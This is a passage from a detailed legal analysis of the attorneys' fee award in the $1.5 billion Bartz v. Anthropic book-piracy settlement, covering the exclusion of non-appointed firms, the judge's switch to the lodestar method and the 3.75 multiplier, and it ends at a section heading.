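Alsup ordered every firm seeking payment to publicly disclose its fee-sharing agreements and proposals by noon on 30 December 2025. The firms also had to disclose any arrangement that would give some class members a better deal than others, and to preserve their emails and messages on these subjects. The firms declared that they had no agreements to share fees with parties or absent class members, and that their agreements with each other covered only work in this case.

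Those declarations largely address the concern about payments back to publishers, since lawyers make them under penalty of perjury. They do less to address the other concern, because a firm could truthfully say that it shares its fee with no publisher and still have been offered a generous fee because publishers listen to it.

Class counsel posted the memorandum and their declarations on the settlement website. They also asked the court to give people more time to opt out, as Alsup had recommended, and the court eventually moved the deadline to 9 February 2026. These steps largely fixed the problem with the notice, at least for anyone who visited the website.

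Alsup also suggested that his successor "might consider" having Harold McElhinny, already the special master for discovery, or another independent lawyer investigate the fee petitions and report on them. No such investigation seems to have taken place, as Martínez-Olguín mentions no investigator or report in her July order. Class counsel had stopped asking for the $75 million in March, which removed the most obvious reason for an investigation but did not settle what the firms had promised each other, or why.

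Lea Bishop, the copyright professor whose objection the judge struck because she was not a class member, thought class counsel had kept the suggestion from the new judge. She accused them of an "affirmative misrepresentation of the record" in their January filing and their March motion for approval. She asked the court to suspend them from representing authors, and to appoint independent lawyers in their place, until an ethics investigation was complete.

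She was partly right. The January statement mentioned Alsup's memorandum and the declarations he had ordered, and the March fee brief described both in more detail, but neither filing mentioned an investigation. The omission was significant because a judge new to the case would learn its history from these filings. "Concealment" is too strong a word, though, because both filings gave the memorandum's docket number, and Martínez-Olguín later relied on the memorandum.

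Bishop also made the memorandum sound stronger than it was. She wrote that Alsup had recommended an investigation before his successor approved anything, but he had only offered it as something to consider, and only for the fee petitions. She also quoted his fear of a deal between publishers "behind the scenes" to show that he had turned against the settlement by December. In the memorandum, those words are a quotation from the September hearing, more than two weeks before he gave the settlement preliminary approval.

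### The July ruling and the appeals

Martínez-Olguín, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dealt with the three firms in two footnotes. In the first, she refused to pay fees to any firm other than class counsel and adopted the reasons in Alsup's memorandum. She did not discuss what each firm had done or cite the "Clean Diesel" decision.

In the second footnote, the judge disallowed $340,000 that non-appointed lawyers had contributed to the fund from which class counsel paid the lawsuit's expenses. This reduced the reimbursement from $2,975,197 to $2,635,197, which Writer Beware missed when it reported that she had granted the request for expenses. She gave no separate reason for the reduction, which is harder to defend than the refusal of fees. Alsup's main worries were inflated multipliers, invented work and payment for influence, and none of these obviously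 applies to money that the firms had already spent at no markup. If the money paid for experts or mediation, the firms covered an expense that benefited the class. The amount comes to less than a dollar for each claimed work.

The publishers' firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, said that their August appeal would focus on the fee order. Cowan DeBaets said that it is appealing the order only as it applies to the firm itself and does not want to change the total fee. Courtney Milan, a novelist who has followed the case, inferred that Cowan DeBaets will probably ask for part of class counsel's award, in which case class members have nothing to lose. The publishers' firms gave no similar assurance about the total fee when they publicly described their appeal.

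Mealey's' *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) likewise reported that the two appeals challenge only the fee part of the judgment. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* said the appeal by the publishers' firms would probably not delay payment to authors. Both appeals were pending in early September 2026.

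The three firms were to receive a quarter of the December request. A quarter of the $101.6 million that the judge awarded would be about $25.4 million.

Appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on fees, but less so on legal errors, and the firms have at least one respectable argument. The Ninth Circuit accepts that lawyers can be paid without having been appointed, and Rule 23(h) requires a judge to explain a fee decision with findings. Martínez-Olguín made no findings of her own about whether these firms had helped the class. She adopted the reasoning of another judge, who had expressly left the decision to her. Class counsel accepted in their March brief that the court would not pay the firms, but they also set out the case for paying them, to preserve the issue for appeal.

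However, the firms kept working after Alsup had told them they would probably never be paid from the fund. The Ninth Circuit could also accept his view that they did class counsel's work, in which case their pay would be class counsel's responsibility, not the class's. Cowan DeBaets seems to have the better chance because it was involved from the beginning, Alsup may have been mistaken about when it appeared, and it is not asking authors or publishers for more money.

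## Choosing between a share of the fund and payment for hours

With only Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser left to pay, Martínez-Olguín had to choose a method for calculating their fee. The usual 25 percent of the fund would have been $375 million, while the lodestar, which is based on hours worked, was about $27.1 million. A judge can adjust either figure, and could in theory reach the same fee by either method, but she has to give reasons for the adjustment. The choice of method therefore tends to determine who has the harder argument. Class counsel wanted a percentage, while Anthropic suggested paying them for their hours.

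### The Ninth Circuit's rules

Most federal appeals courts favor a percentage with a lodestar cross-check, according to the *Declaration of Professor William B. Rubenstein* (2025). The Ninth Circuit leaves the choice of method to the trial judge, as long as the resulting fee is reasonable. It encourages but does not require a cross-check. The Northern District of California makes lawyers report their hours even when they ask for a percentage.

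In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), the Ninth Circuit listed circumstances that a judge may weigh when choosing a percentage:

- whether the lawyers achieved an exceptional result
- how risky the case was for them
- whether their work produced benefits beyond the cash
- the market rate in that field of law
- the burdens they bore during the case
- whether they worked on contingency

The list is not exhaustive. The court also said that judges must consider the size of a very large fund. It refused to require that the percentage fall as the fund grows, but repeated an earlier warning that the 25 percent benchmark is "of little assistance" with a megafund, usually a fund above $100 million.

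In the *Bluetooth* headset case (2011), the court gave judges a more definite instruction. If 25 percent of a megafund would give the lawyers windfall profits "in light of the hours spent on the case," the judge should lower the percentage or use the lodestar method instead. The court explained that windfalls happen because a fund is often bigger only when more people share the claim, without any extra work by the lawyers to enlarge it. In the Anthropic case, class counsel had a good answer on why the fund was large, but a much weaker one on whether the fee was a windfall for the hours they worked.

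Christen (2020) applied these rules for a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel in *In re Optical Disk Drive Products Antitrust Litigation*, a case about price-fixing in computer disk drives. Two objectors wanted the court to require declining percentages, and the panel replied that *Vizcaino* had already rejected such a rule. But it also criticized the lawyers for relying on the 25 percent benchmark, which they had described as "granite" in a related appeal. In the Anthropic case, class counsel cited the opinion to show that no rule required a lower percentage, while Martínez-Olguín used it to show that the 25 percent benchmark gave little guidance.

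She treated all three decisions as current law in July 2026. Another judge of her court, the Northern District of California, had relied on *Bluetooth* and *Optical Disk Drive* in *In re Zoom Securities Litigation* (November 2025). The lawyers in that case asked for 18.75 percent, noting that it was well below the benchmark. The judge objected that this would pay them far more, relative to their work, than lawyers had received in a larger and more complicated case. Anthropic cited the decision against class counsel, who answered that the *Zoom* lawyers had worked only 3,527 hours and taken no depositions. That is a fair distinction, since by December 2025 class counsel had worked more than six times as many hours and had taken or defended over 20 depositions. But *Zoom* still weighs against the argument that a fee must be reasonable because it is below 25 percent.

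### The case for a percentage

Class counsel attached a declaration by Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, to their first fee motion. *Bartz class counsel file motion for attorneys fees* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reported that the motion called a 20 percent fee conservative compared with fees in some other megafund cases. In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees*, class counsel relied on Fitzpatrick for the main argument for a percentage fee, that it gives lawyers and class members the same interest in a larger recovery.

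Suppose Anthropic had offered $1 billion, and class counsel thought another 2,000 hours of work might raise the offer to $1.5 billion. With a fee of 12.5 percent, they would earn another $62.5 million if the offer rose and nothing more if it didn't. Paid at their average rate of almost $790 an hour, they would earn about $1.6 million for the same work, before any multiplier, whether or not Anthropic raised its offer. Lawyers who expect to be paid by the hour have a reason to do the work but much less reason to care whether it succeeds. They also have little reason to turn down an adequate offer in the hope of a better one.

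Hourly payment also rewards slow work, because lawyers who take twice as long have twice the lodestar. Rubenstein warned that relying too heavily on the cross-check can also encourage lawyers to prolong a case. Class counsel paid for his opinion, but he has long supported cross-checks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court appointed him to defend a judge's decision to cut a large fee request. His concern applies to this case, in which class counsel signed a term sheet about a year after filing suit. Rubenstein calculated that they recovered about $57,300 per hour worked, 3.6 times the median in nine settlements of similar size.

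The high recovery per hour helps class counsel less than it appears to, because it could result from a very large class rather than very efficient lawyers. Twice as many books at the same price per book would have doubled the recovery per hour without any improvement in the lawyers' work.

The third argument for a percentage is that clients agree to one when they hire lawyers on contingency. *Vizcaino* lets judges consider such agreements, and the lead plaintiffs in that case had promised their lawyers 30 percent. Class counsel said that 12.5 percent was far below the market rate for an individual copyright suit against an AI company. This is probably true but not very informative, because a single author with a claim worth a few thousand dollars has no bargaining power and little to offer a lawyer. If the owners of 482,460 books could have negotiated together, they would surely have demanded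 a lower rate.

A percentage doesn't perfectly align the lawyers' interests with the class's either. At 12.5 percent, lawyers must add $8 to the recovery to earn another dollar, but they bear the whole cost of the extra work. They may therefore settle too early, when a few thousand more hours would have been worthwhile for the class but not for them. Even so, a percentage gives lawyers a stronger reason to seek a good result than hourly payment does, and none of the arguments about large funds refutes that.

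### Why very large funds are different

The objectors in *Optical Disk Drive* argued that "it isn't ten times as hard" to try a $100 million case as a $10 million one. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the general point, as have other appeals courts. In the Anthropic case, the central legal question was whether the company could download pirated books to build a library. Answering it would have taken much the same research, depositions and argument whether the class owned 5,000 books or 500,000.

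Some of the work does grow with the size of the class, such as matching Anthropic's files to copyright registrations, answering thousands of questions from authors and dealing with conflicting claims. But the settlement administrator does much of this, and the fund pays for that separately.

Under the settlement's terms, the number of books could directly affect the fee. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) explained that Anthropic would pay an additional $3,000 for each work beyond 500,000. An extra 10,000 works would have added $30 million to the fund and $3.75 million to a 12.5 percent fee. Class counsel would have had to check those works, but that would have cost far less than $3.75 million. The list stayed below 500,000, so Anthropic owed nothing extra.

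The strongest reason for looking at the hours in a megafund case, it seems to me, is that hours measure what the lawyers stood to lose, unlike the size of the fund. Class counsel could argue that they deserved a large fee because they had risked a great deal, working without pay against several of the largest law firms in the world on a kind of case that no lawyer had won before. But they risked their time and expenses, some $25 million by December 2025, and would have run almost the same risk if the same work had produced a fund half as large.

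### Percentages that fall as the fund grows

A judge can limit the lawyers' windfall while keeping some of their incentive to win more by using lower percentages for larger funds. But if the lower percentage applies to the whole fund, a larger settlement can reduce the lawyers' fee. For example, if the rate is 25 percent for funds up to $100 million and 20 percent for larger ones, the lawyers get $25 million from a $100 million settlement but only $22 million from a $110 million settlement.

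Marginal brackets avoid this problem. They work like income tax, with each rate applying only to the money inside its bracket. With some invented rates, the Anthropic fund would produce this fee:

| Part of the fund | Rate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 25% | $25 million |
| Next $400 million | 15% | $60 million |
| Last $1 billion | 5% | $50 million |
| Whole fund | 9% | $135 million |

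The lawyers would always gain from a larger recovery, although they would keep only 5 cents of each dollar above $500 million. The rates are hard to choose. If the rate above $500 million were 10 percent, the fee would be $185 million, almost exactly what class counsel requested. At 2 percent it would be $105 million, close to what Martínez-Olguín awarded. A judge who sets the brackets after seeing the settlement can justify almost any fee. Brackets set that late also can't influence the lawyers, who have already finished negotiating.

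Vaughn Walker, the first judge in the *Optical Disk Drive* case, dealt with this by asking for fee proposals at the start. Three groups of lawyers competed to represent the consumers. Hagens Berman, the firm he chose, submitted a sealed grid of fee percentages that rose as the case advanced and fell as the recovery grew. The proposed fee never went above 14 percent of the recovery from any defendant, including the firm's expenses. At least one rival had made a cheaper offer.

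Six years later, before a different judge, Hagens Berman asked for 25 percent of a $124.5 million fund, plus expenses. Its motion did not mention that it had proposed a different fee structure. When class members objected, the firm said the fee grid in its bid would have given it 12 to 13 percent. The new judge still awarded the 25 percent, probably without having seen the bid. The Ninth Circuit set aside the award because the judge had not adequately explained the difference between the bid and the award, and held that a competitive bid is the starting point for a reasonable fee.

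The correction was expensive for the firm. The Ninth Circuit set aside awards totaling $52.78 million in fees and expenses, and the trial court then awarded $31.03 million in fees, as the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Indirect Purchaser Class v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd*, a later appeal in the same litigation. An objector thought the new award was still too high, and the Ninth Circuit partly agreed, according to Law Street Media's *Ninth Circuit Trims Attorneys' Fees in Optical Disk Drive Antitrust Case*.

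The bid is better evidence of the market rate in very large cases than the contingency fees that individual authors pay. It suggests that competing firms will accept well below 25 percent, and an even lower percentage of a larger recovery. But it comes from only one auction, and trial courts seldom hold auctions. Class counsel in the Anthropic case might also have bid higher, because they had no government investigation to build on, whereas the disk-drive lawyers could follow a criminal investigation by the Justice Department. Martínez-Olguín did not refer to any such bid in her order.

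### What made the class so large

In its opposition to the fee request, filed on 17 December 2025, Anthropic argued that "[t]he number of works on the Works List drove the total recovery," a sentence that class counsel quoted in their reply. Anthropic did not propose an amount for class counsel, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted at the time.

Alsup took a similar view in a memorandum six days later. He wrote that even class counsel's own 15 percent "would bust all belief" in what he called a "gigafund" case. He quoted the explanation of windfalls from *Bluetooth* but strengthened it with his own words in brackets, calling the recovery "overwhelmingly" a factor of class size, with a "vanishing" relationship to counsel's efforts. Unfortunately, he did not discuss how the class had become so large, though he had managed the case from close to its beginning and knew more about that than his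 successor could.

Class counsel said in March that they had originally sued over Books3, a much smaller collection of pirated books, because the public did not know that Anthropic had used Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. They said Anthropic tried to limit the exchange of evidence to its commercially released models, which would have kept the two larger libraries out of the case. By their account, the company produced the millions of files it had taken from those libraries only after counsel filed several motions to compel. Counsel then worked out how Anthropic had used the files and compiled the Works List. They argued that without this work the recovery would have been "far smaller or perhaps non-existent."

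Rubenstein repeated the point about discovery, but he was passing on what class counsel had told him. Neither Alsup nor Martínez-Olguín contradicted it. If it is right, the size of this class was directly related to the lawyers' efforts, and the usual explanation for a windfall does not fit the case very well.

Anthropic and others also helped to make the class large. One of Anthropic's co-founders copied five million books from Library Genesis in June 2021, according to Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* in the Northern District of California. Class counsel uncovered the copying but did not influence how many books were copied.

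Alsup also contributed by proposing a broader class, although the plaintiffs suggested refinements. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* credits him with inventing the class definition himself and bringing in publishers, estates and other owners. The broader class probably affected the size of the fund less than who shares it, because Anthropic pays per work, not per owner. The lawyers' original proposal already included authors who had signed their copyrights over to publishers.

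Class counsel's best work may have had little to do with class size. In Susman Godfrey's *Litigator of the Week* (2025), Justin Nelson attributed the settlement to the lawyers' decision to treat the downloading as a separate wrong. The lawyers compared it to teenagers using file-sharing networks to get free music and films. If they had attacked only the training, the case might have ended when Alsup ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. In the same month as that ruling, another judge on the same court ruled for Meta on fair use in a suit by other authors.

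Both sides were therefore partly right. Class counsel's work produced the large recovery, and they deserved to be paid well for it. But they did not show that their effort grew with each additional book in the pirate libraries, and their legal theory would have been just as clever if Anthropic had downloaded a tenth as many. A 12.5 percent fee would still have paid them roughly $390 for each book on the list.

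### Anthropic's interest in a low fee

Anthropic would get no money back from the fund, so it could not save anything by persuading the judge to cut the fee. Class counsel thought Anthropic was looking ahead to lawsuits over claims the settlement leaves open, because good lawyers are less likely to take those cases if this one pays badly. Geman and Nelson added that Anthropic's law firms also defend other AI companies, and named OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity among the firms' past or present clients.

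They also complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how many hours its own lawyers had worked or what they had charged. Those figures would have shown what a company that chooses and supervises its lawyers pays by the hour for work on the same case. The comparison would have been useful but imperfect, because lawyers who are paid win or lose need no extra reward for risk.

Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its argument but not to ignore it. The number of works and the decisions Anthropic cited are public. Two judges with no stake in future lawsuits also came to think the fee was too high.

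Class counsel's complaint raises a harder question about whom the judge should protect. Once the money is in the fund, every class member is better off with a lower fee. Before the lawsuit, the same people would have wanted a fee large enough to attract lawyers who could win it. A judge who thinks only of the class at the end of the case will tend to pay too little, which will hurt authors whose claims nobody has brought yet. Supporters of the percentage method usually judge a fee by what clients would have agreed to at the beginning. Those who call the fee a windfall rely more on hindsight, since they judge what the lawyers deserve by the hours the case eventually took.

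### Why the judge chose the hours

In her July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín compared the requested fee with the hours, as *Bluetooth* instructs. At 12.5 percent, class counsel would have received 6.92 times their lodestar, which she thought far too high for a large case in the Ninth Circuit. She did not reject percentages for megafunds in general, but she concluded that one would produce a windfall here, given the hours and the size of the fund. She switched to the lodestar method and awarded 3.75 times the lodestar, or $101.6 million. Another judge of her court had also switched to that method in 2015, in a case about hiring practices at technology companies, when the lawyers wanted 4.8 times their lodestar.

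She answered the discovery argument in a footnote. Even if class counsel had enlarged the class by uncovering the full extent of the piracy, she wrote, this was "expected of any adequate class counsel" and did not make a percentage fee less of a windfall. She said the same about their claim to have worked efficiently. She considered the lodestar method more suitable in this case because a multiplier could reward them for settling quickly and account for how their efficiency had reduced their lodestar.

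This answer is probably legally sufficient, but it is not very satisfying. Lawyers are expected to do most of the things that courts pay them for, so that competent lawyers would have pursued the discovery is little evidence of what it was worth. She also did not resolve whether class counsel's efforts had made the class large, as they argued. She replied that the fee would be a windfall either way. That follows from the instruction in *Bluetooth*, but it is harder to reconcile with the court's explanation that windfalls arise when the size of a fund has no direct relationship to the lawyers' work.

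Her point about efficiency has a similar weakness. Lawyers who do a job in half the usual time need twice the multiplier to earn the same fee, but she had just treated a high multiplier as the sign of a windfall. Efficient lawyers will reach any ceiling on multipliers sooner than slow ones, which is the problem Rubenstein had warned about.

Under *Bluetooth*, she could also have kept the percentage method and lowered the rate. Class counsel had already reduced their request to half the benchmark, and she could have cut it further, to 8 or 10 percent for example. She preferred the lodestar method because a multiplier can reward a swift and efficient settlement, but a lower percentage would have rewarded one too. She did not discuss Fitzpatrick's broader argument about incentives.

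She also checked the award as a share of the fund. It came to just under 6.8 percent, which she found reasonable partly because *Vizcaino* had listed fees of between 2.8 and 40 percent in other cases. That range would have supported the 12.5 percent she had rejected just as well.

An appeals court might still have upheld her decision. The Ninth Circuit overturns a choice of method only for an abuse of discretion, and it requires only a "concise but clear" explanation. She identified the windfall, compared it with the hours as the court had instructed, and used a method that the court allows. Class counsel did not appeal, though they had about $86 million to gain.

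## Counting the hours and setting the multiplier

Once Martínez-Olguín had chosen the lodestar method, she had to decide how many hours class counsel could charge for, at what rates, and with what multiplier. She accepted their hours and rates in full and cut only the multiplier. Her July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California comes down to two steps:

34,381.6 hours × about $788 an hour = $27,082,963

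$27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111

The $788 hourly rate is an average across lawyers whose rates ran from $550 to $2,250. After the multiplier, the lawyers earned an average of about $2,950 an hour, more than the normal rate of the most expensive lawyer on the case. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* makes the same calculation. It calls the award restrained compared with the original $300 million request, but still "a very large fee by any ordinary measure."

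Each full point on the multiplier was worth $27.1 million, or 1.8 percent of the fund.

| Multiplier | Fee | Share of the fund | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal rates) | $27.1 million | 1.8% | $790 |
| 2.5 | $67.7 million | 4.5% | $1,970 |
| 3.75 (awarded) | $101.6 million | 6.8% | $2,950 |
| 5.5 | $149.0 million | 9.9% | $4,330 |
| 6.92 (requested) | $187.5 million | 12.5% | $5,450 |

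### How a judge tests hours and rates

Lawyers can charge for hours that a reasonable lawyer would have worked given what was known at the time. Rubenstein cited an appeals court's warning against judging hours in hindsight. Class counsel could therefore charge for preparing for a trial that the settlement made unnecessary.

How closely a judge examines the hours depends on how they will be used. If the lodestar is only a cross-check on a percentage, the Ninth Circuit lets judges rely on the lawyers' summaries instead of their billing records. Rubenstein followed that standard in December 2025, when class counsel were asking for a percentage, and he neither saw nor requested an hour-by-hour breakdown.

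By July the fee was based on the lodestar, so every unnecessary hour would cost the class about $2,950. Martínez-Olguín still approved all the hours in one sentence, citing the totals in the two firms' declarations. She had no specific dispute to resolve, because class members who objected to the size of the fee hadn't challenged particular hours. But she relied largely on the lawyers' own count of their hours for the lodestar, which she then multiplied by 3.75.

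Courts usually test rates against what lawyers of similar skill and experience charge in the same district. She found that class counsel's rates met this test, though she gave no examples of what other firms charge. The average rate of $788 is more useful to a judge than the top rate of $2,250. If nobody billed less than $550, that average means at most 14 percent of the hours could have been billed at the top rate. Much of the work must have been done near the bottom of the range, which is some reassurance that senior partners were not billing routine tasks at their own rates.

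In his December memorandum for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup noticed that class counsel had included the time of Samuel Issacharoff, a law professor at New York University, in their own lodestar. Issacharoff apparently wanted no multiplier for himself, but if his hours stayed in the total, the firms would collect the multiplier on his work. This might have deserved a question, but Martínez-Olguín did not mention him, and the amount is probably small.

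### Signs of padding

Lawyers can have a reason to exaggerate their hours under either method. If the judge sets the fee by the lodestar, extra hours raise the fee. If the judge awards a percentage, extra hours leave the fee unchanged but lower the multiplier, so the fee looks more modest.

Typical warning signs of inflated hours are several lawyers attending the same deposition, partners reviewing routine documents, vague descriptions of work, and a surge of hours after a settlement. Excluding the non-appointed firms from the fee dealt with most of Alsup's concern about duplicated and invented work.

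Rubenstein looked for padded hours by comparing the case with nine others that produced funds of at least $1 billion in today's money. Lawyers in those cases worked between 37,466 and 677,000 hours. He put the Anthropic total at 26,191 hours by December 2025. Because longer cases take more hours, he also divided each total by the number of days the case had lasted. The median was 95 hours a day, compared with 55.6 in the Anthropic case.

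The comparison uses only nine cases, from a database of fee awards reported between 2007 and 2011. Rubenstein's total for the Anthropic case is about 3,700 hours higher than the figure the judge used for the same date, apparently because it includes lawyers outside the two appointed firms. But that error would make class counsel look less efficient than they were. Even their full total of 34,382 hours, including work they had not yet done, is below the lowest total among the nine cases.

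The work they described also seems to fit the hours. Besides the depositions, they litigated 17 discovery motions, inspected at least three terabytes of training data and answered hundreds of formal requests from Anthropic. Rubenstein estimated that the hours equaled about nine lawyers working roughly full time from the suit's filing to December 2025.

The hours after the settlement are harder to assess. In *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees*, class counsel reported another 5,138.5 hours between 1 December 2025 and 15 March 2026, or about 49 hours a day. The two firms had averaged about 48 hours a day from the start of the lawsuit to 1 December, so they were logging hours at about the same rate as before, although they no longer had depositions to take or a trial to prepare for.

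These hours could have an innocent explanation. The claims deadline was approaching, and class counsel were writing the motion for final approval, running webinars and meeting the settlement administrator every week. They had also answered more than 2,000 inquiries from class members over 25 weeks, but even an hour for each would account for fewer than half of the 5,138.5 hours, and some of the inquiries came before December. A judge examining only part of the billing records should probably have started with this period, though none of this shows that class counsel padded their time.

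### Paying for future work

More than a third of the hours in the lodestar were a forecast. Class counsel had recorded 22,490.6 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027:

- Lieff Cabraser had recorded about 13,149 hours and projected 6,535 more.
- Susman Godfrey had recorded about 9,342 and projected 5,356 more.

Martínez-Olguín described the 22,490.6 hours as class counsel's "actual" time, but that number was more than seven months old when she ruled. Class counsel had told her in March they had reached 27,629 hours. The total did not change, because they kept their original forecast and their 2025 rates. In three and a half months they had used 43 percent of the hours they projected for 15 months, so the forecast was more likely too low than too high.

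Lawyers in a class action have to see the claims process through, and it makes sense to pay them for that. It is more doubtful that they should receive 3.75 times their normal rates for it, because most of the risk that a multiplier rewards had gone by December 2025. By then, Anthropic had agreed to pay and Alsup had given preliminary approval.

Class counsel still faced some risk, because the new judge could have rejected the settlement or an appeal could have undone it. They were also advancing up to $15 million to run the claims process and might not have got it back. But these risks were much smaller than those they took when they filed the suit.

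Class counsel valued their 5,138.5 hours from the winter at $3,427,087, or $667 an hour. At that rate, all 11,891 projected hours would be worth about $7.9 million. A multiplier of 3.75 raises that to $29.7 million, an increase of nearly $22 million, or just under $50 for each claimed work.

The judge could also have reached $101.6 million by paying normal rates for the projected work and applying a multiplier of about 4.9 to the earlier work. That multiplier would be above the range of 1 to 4 that she cited. A single multiplier for the whole case is simpler, and she may have chosen a lower one because so much of the work carried little risk, though she did not give that reason.

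The projected hours increased the fee in July, whereas in class counsel's December request for $300 million they had lowered the multiplier from 13.45 to 9.32, which made the fee easier to defend. Without those hours, the July lodestar would have been about $19.2 million, using the same estimate of $667 an hour for the projected work, and a multiplier of 3.75 would have produced a fee of about $72 million.

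She did protect the class against an inflated forecast. If the final lodestar falls short of $27,082,963, class counsel must report it, and she can take a fee reduction from the 10 percent she is holding back. The precaution is sensible, but it gives the firms a reason to keep recording time until they reach that figure. A judge could avoid the problem by applying the multiplier only to work done before the settlement and paying the lawyers their normal rates for later work as they complete it.

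### Why 3.75?

The basic case for a multiplier is arithmetic. Lawyers who are paid in only one of every four similar cases need four times their normal rates in that case to earn what they would have earned by the hour. In general:

break-even multiplier = 1 ÷ chance of being paid

Class counsel would break even with a multiplier of 3.75 if their chance of being paid had been about 27 percent, and with a multiplier of 6.92 if it had been about 14 percent. The true break-even multipliers are somewhat lower, because lawyers often lose weak cases before spending many hours on them. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the expenses that lawyers lose along with their time.

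Neither judge estimated the chance of success. By the fall of 2025 Alsup thought the authors had "a strong case on the downloading," but he had already ruled in their favor on part of it. The multiplier depends on how the case looked when the lawyers were deciding whether to put in the hours.

The Ninth Circuit tells judges to consider the benefit to the class, which matters most, as well as the quality of the lawyers' work, the difficulty and novelty of the case, and the risk of not being paid.

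On quality, Martínez-Olguín repeated Alsup's finding that class counsel were experienced in class actions and willing to go to trial. On benefit, class counsel had told her in May that the settlement was "the creation of class counsel" (Varona, 2026, *Authors' Attys Call Anthropic's $1.5B IP Deal Their 'Creation'*). She agreed that the result was very good. She noted that $3,000 per work was four times the ordinary statutory minimum and about ten times the most that an earlier, rejected settlement with Google would have paid for a book. She also credited class counsel with making Anthropic destroy the pirated files.

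She covered novelty and risk in two sentences, saying that class counsel had faced major law firms in an unsettled area of law and could have recovered nothing. Rubenstein had listed nine kinds of risk. The more persuasive are that class counsel had no government investigation to build on and that two firms carried nearly all the cost. He also pointed out that Anthropic could afford a long defense but might not have been able to pay a very large judgment, since it had reported no profits the previous year.

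Some of these factors overlap with the lodestar. In *Perdue v. Kenny A.* (2010), the Supreme Court explained that a difficult case normally takes more hours and better lawyers normally charge higher rates, so a multiplier for difficulty or skill can pay for the same thing twice. That case was about fees paid by the losing side, and its limits do not apply directly to fees from a settlement fund. But the concern is reasonable here too, since a lawyer who charges $2,250 an hour is already being paid for skill. Risk and results are better reasons for a high multiplier than difficulty or skill.

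All the factors that Martínez-Olguín discussed favored class counsel. They explain why she chose a high multiplier, but they would have supported 5 about as well as 3.75. She seems to have chosen the lower number because the Ninth Circuit had observed that multipliers generally range from 1 to 4. She also mentioned Alsup's multiplier of 5.5 in the Wells Fargo case, where the lawyers had gone through a trial and two appeals. Class counsel had done neither, which is a good reason to give them a lower multiplier.

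The range of 1 to 4 describes past awards and is not a limit. It comes from a footnote in *Vizcaino* that summarized a survey where 20 of 24 multipliers fell in that range. Rubenstein found a similar pattern in later research. The average multiplier was about 2 across all class actions and 3.2 in those with larger funds, although "larger" in some of these studies meant less than $100 million.

He gave two plausible reasons to think that such averages are too low. Judges calculate a multiplier in only about half of class actions, and lawyers are more likely to volunteer one when it is small. He also listed 94 cases with multipliers of 4 or more, up to 19, but said that the list was not meant to be representative. The list shows that judges sometimes approve high multipliers, but not how often they do or whether they were right to.

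By these standards, 3.75 is generous but not extraordinary. The judge's reasons fit a multiplier of 3.5 or 4 equally well, although the lower one would have saved the class $6.8 million and the higher one would have cost it the same amount. Some arbitrariness is unavoidable when a judge has to turn words like "novel" and "risky" into a number. She could have reduced it by explaining how she treated the projected hours, or how much she added for a quick settlement.

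### Efficiency and the multiplier

Rubenstein thought that efficient lawyers deserve a higher multiplier, because cutting their fee for finishing early would encourage others to prolong their cases. To earn $187.5 million at a multiplier of 3.75, class counsel would have needed a lodestar of $50 million, or about 63,500 hours at their average rate. That is about 29,000 hours more than they expected to work, but it would not have looked suspicious, because it is well within the range of the nine cases Rubenstein used for comparison. A slower team could therefore have won the same $1.5 billion for the class and collected $86 million more in fees.

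Class counsel could not have added those hours safely, because they could have lost the whole settlement by waiting. Trial was only months away when they settled, and Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. The temptation to delay is greater in cases with no trial date, where the defendant's offer is likely to stay open and the judge has little way of knowing that the lawyers could have accepted it a year earlier.

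Martínez-Olguín answered, following the trial judge in the Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" litigation, that a multiplier can itself reward a swift settlement. That is correct in principle, but it works only if efficient lawyers get a higher multiplier than slow ones. She explained the 3.75 multiplier in terms of quality, benefit, novelty and risk, and did not mention speed. Her award was also within the range that judges use for lawyers of ordinary efficiency.

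Rubenstein's argument does not justify the full request either. He wrote his opinion in support of a $300 million fee, and he said class counsel had earned a "significant" multiplier without specifying a number. He still considered the cross-check the best available tool for detecting a windfall. A judge could have accepted everything he said about efficiency and chosen a multiplier above 4 but well below 6.92.

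## Comparing the fee with those in other very large settlements

Class counsel and Judge Martínez-Olguín both compared the requested fee with fees in other cases, including some of the same ones. Class counsel mainly compared percentages, which made their request for 12.5 percent of the fund look modest. The judge mainly compared multipliers, and the request looked extravagant at 6.92 times the lodestar.

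In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees*, class counsel listed six settlements in which lawyers received between 20 and 33 percent. The newest was *College Athlete NIL*, over payments to athletes for the use of their names, images and likenesses. The others were a privacy case against Facebook, a price-fixing case about flat screens (*TFT-LCD*), a securities case against Household International, a suit by corn farmers against Syngenta, and an antitrust case against Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Class counsel gave no multiplier for any of the six. They defended their own multiplier by citing a separate group of older and much smaller cases.

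In her July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín compared multipliers rather than percentages. She called a multiplier of 6.92 "far outside the range" for very large settlements in the Ninth Circuit, citing the Facebook case, where it was 1.99, and *High-Tech Employee*, a case about technology companies that had agreed not to recruit each other's staff. She mentioned that the Facebook lawyers had received 25 percent of their fund but didn't discuss that figure.

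### The percentages and multipliers side by side

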